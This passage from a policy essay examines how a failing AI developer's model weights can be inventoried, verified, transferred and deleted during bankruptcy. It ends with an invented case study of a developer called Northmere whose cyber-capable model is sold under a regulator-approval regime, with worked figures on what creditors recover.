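| Escrow of keys | Trustee may recover the key | Can stop release to an unapproved buyer |
| Deletion terms in licences | Can survive the developer's failure; weaker if the licensee fails | Can apply in both cases |
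| Limits on pledging weights | Bind only lenders that agree, and the parties can waive them | Bind every lender and anyone who buys the debt |

### Handing over the model

Even when a buyer has been approved, the handover should leave as few copies of the weights behind as possible. The seller should first stop anyone from making new copies and require two people to authorise any access to decrypted weights. Engineers should search for existing copies only after this freeze, or their inventory will be out of date by the time they finish.

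The inventory should cover production servers, backups, training checkpoints, licensees' machines and any copy made for a lender or bidder. It should also include compressed versions and smaller models trained on the main model's outputs. Storage records and cloud bills are useful evidence because somebody has to pay to store a file of several terabytes. Network logs can show large transfers, but only if the company kept them. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

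Engineers then calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. The buyer can hash each file it receives to confirm that it matches the one described in the contract. It can also search servers for exact copies by looking for files with the same hash. This search misses copies that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or encrypted, because those changes produce a different hash.

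A recent proposal for "proof of retention" uses more cryptography and was designed to let a developer prove that it still has the weights of a retired model. An auditor first confirms that a file is the model and registers its fingerprint. Without the auditor's check, a developer could register a file of zeros and later prove only that it had kept those zeros. The developer then posts short mathematical proofs that it still has the registered file, and anyone can check them without seeing the file's contents.

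One way to make such proofs is to divide the file into many blocks and challenge the developer on a random sample. If 1% of the blocks were missing, 460 random challenges would catch this with a probability of 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%. Error-correcting codes can repair smaller losses. This method has an advantage over escrow because it doesn't require a new copy of the weights. The proposal estimates that storing a model for 30 years would cost about $10,000. During a bankruptcy, regular proofs could reassure creditors and a prospective buyer that the archive was intact.

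A proof of retention shows that at least one copy of the weights exists, whereas a proof of deletion must show that no copy exists anywhere. A mathematical check on one machine cannot show this, because the weights may already have been copied to another. It can show that a particular device no longer holds them, provided the device has a known amount of memory. The verifier fills all of that memory with random data and asks for the data back, which the device can return only by overwriting whatever was there before.

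Sellers therefore have to rely on several kinds of incomplete evidence. They can wipe or destroy disks in front of a witness, collect signed statements from hosts and staff, and keep logs for later investigation. If all the backups were encrypted, destroying the key makes them useless at once, including any that nobody has found. This works only if nobody kept a copy of the key or a decrypted version of the weights. The contract should set heavy financial penalties for false statements about deletion, and the buyer should plan for the possibility that a copy remains.

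The buyer should first receive the encrypted archive and check its fingerprint, then get the decryption key only after payment and approval. It should then re-encrypt the weights under a new key that nobody at the seller has seen. The seller's accounts and passwords should stop working on the same day, except those of staff who are still helping under a supervised transition agreement.

### An invented failure

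Suppose Northmere, an invented developer in California, has a model called Tern that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tern is a year old and no longer attracts many customers. Northmere owes $1.5 billion to secured lenders, $2 billion to its cloud host and $500 million to other unsecured creditors. A bank runs Tern on its own machines under licence. Assume Congress has enacted the approval rule, the special trustee, the limit on lenders and the government's right to match a bid. Northmere has filed a wind-down plan and arranged a $60 million custody bond.

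Northmere misses payroll on a Friday. Without the safeguards, it would not have to warn any security agency, and engineers with access to Tern might start looking for other jobs that evening. Under the plan, managers notify the regulator, freeze copying and use the bond to pay the 25 people who run the servers and guard the keys. Because the missed payroll triggers this step, rather than a bankruptcy filing, it does not depend on a clause that a court would strike out.

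The lenders declare a default on the following Tuesday, day 4. One of them wants to sell Tern privately to an investment fund, but the lending rule prevents that lender from taking the file. On day 6, Northmere files for Chapter 11, which halts enforcement of the loan. The court appoints a trustee from the regulator's list. She can now refuse former managers access, and the bank's licence stays in force.

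The inventory takes two weeks. The plan listed 37 copies, but the engineers find 41. A fingerprint search finds two of the extra copies in an old backup. It misses the other two, which are compressed versions that a contractor made for testing, because their fingerprints are different. An engineer notices them on a storage bill. The team also finds a small model trained on Tern's outputs. Tests on Northmere's own servers show that it can exploit some known flaws but not discover new ones, so the regulator lets the trustee sell it without restrictions. The testers admit that a more skilful attacker might be able to do more with it.

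Bidders test Tern through a supervised connection, without receiving the weights. By day 40 the trustee has two serious offers, $2.6 billion from a newly formed fund and $1.9 billion from a competing developer. On day 60 the regulator refuses to approve the fund because it has no security staff and will not name all of its investors. The competitor already has approval. The antitrust agencies are unhappy to see one frontier developer acquire another's best model, but decide not to sue because no other approved buyer has made an offer. The government chooses not to match the bid.

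Leaving aside the ordinary costs of the case, which would be similar under either offer, the refusal falls entirely on unsecured creditors:

| | Fund's offer | Competitor's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2.6bn | $1.9bn |
| Paid to secured lenders | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Left for unsecured creditors, who are owed $2.5bn | $1.1bn | $0.4bn |
| Recovery per dollar owed | 44 cents | 16 cents |

The cloud host is owed most of the unsecured debt, so the decision costs it about $560 million. It objects to the sale while Tern's working copies are still on its servers. The judge overrules the objection because the statute leaves her no power to approve the fund. Under current law, the fund would probably have won. If Congress thought this too harsh on creditors, it could compensate them for part of the $700 million difference, which would also make lenders less wary of lending to other AI developers.

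The sale closes on day 86, which is 80 days after the filing. The competitor checks Tern's fingerprint, pays, and receives three of the five parts of the key. It then re-encrypts the weights under its own key. The trustee destroys the old key, and the cloud host wipes its servers in front of a witness. The bank keeps its copy and must still guard it, a duty the competitor can now enforce. The contractor, who worked from home, signs a statement that he has deleted the two compressed versions and made no others, but nobody has examined his computer.
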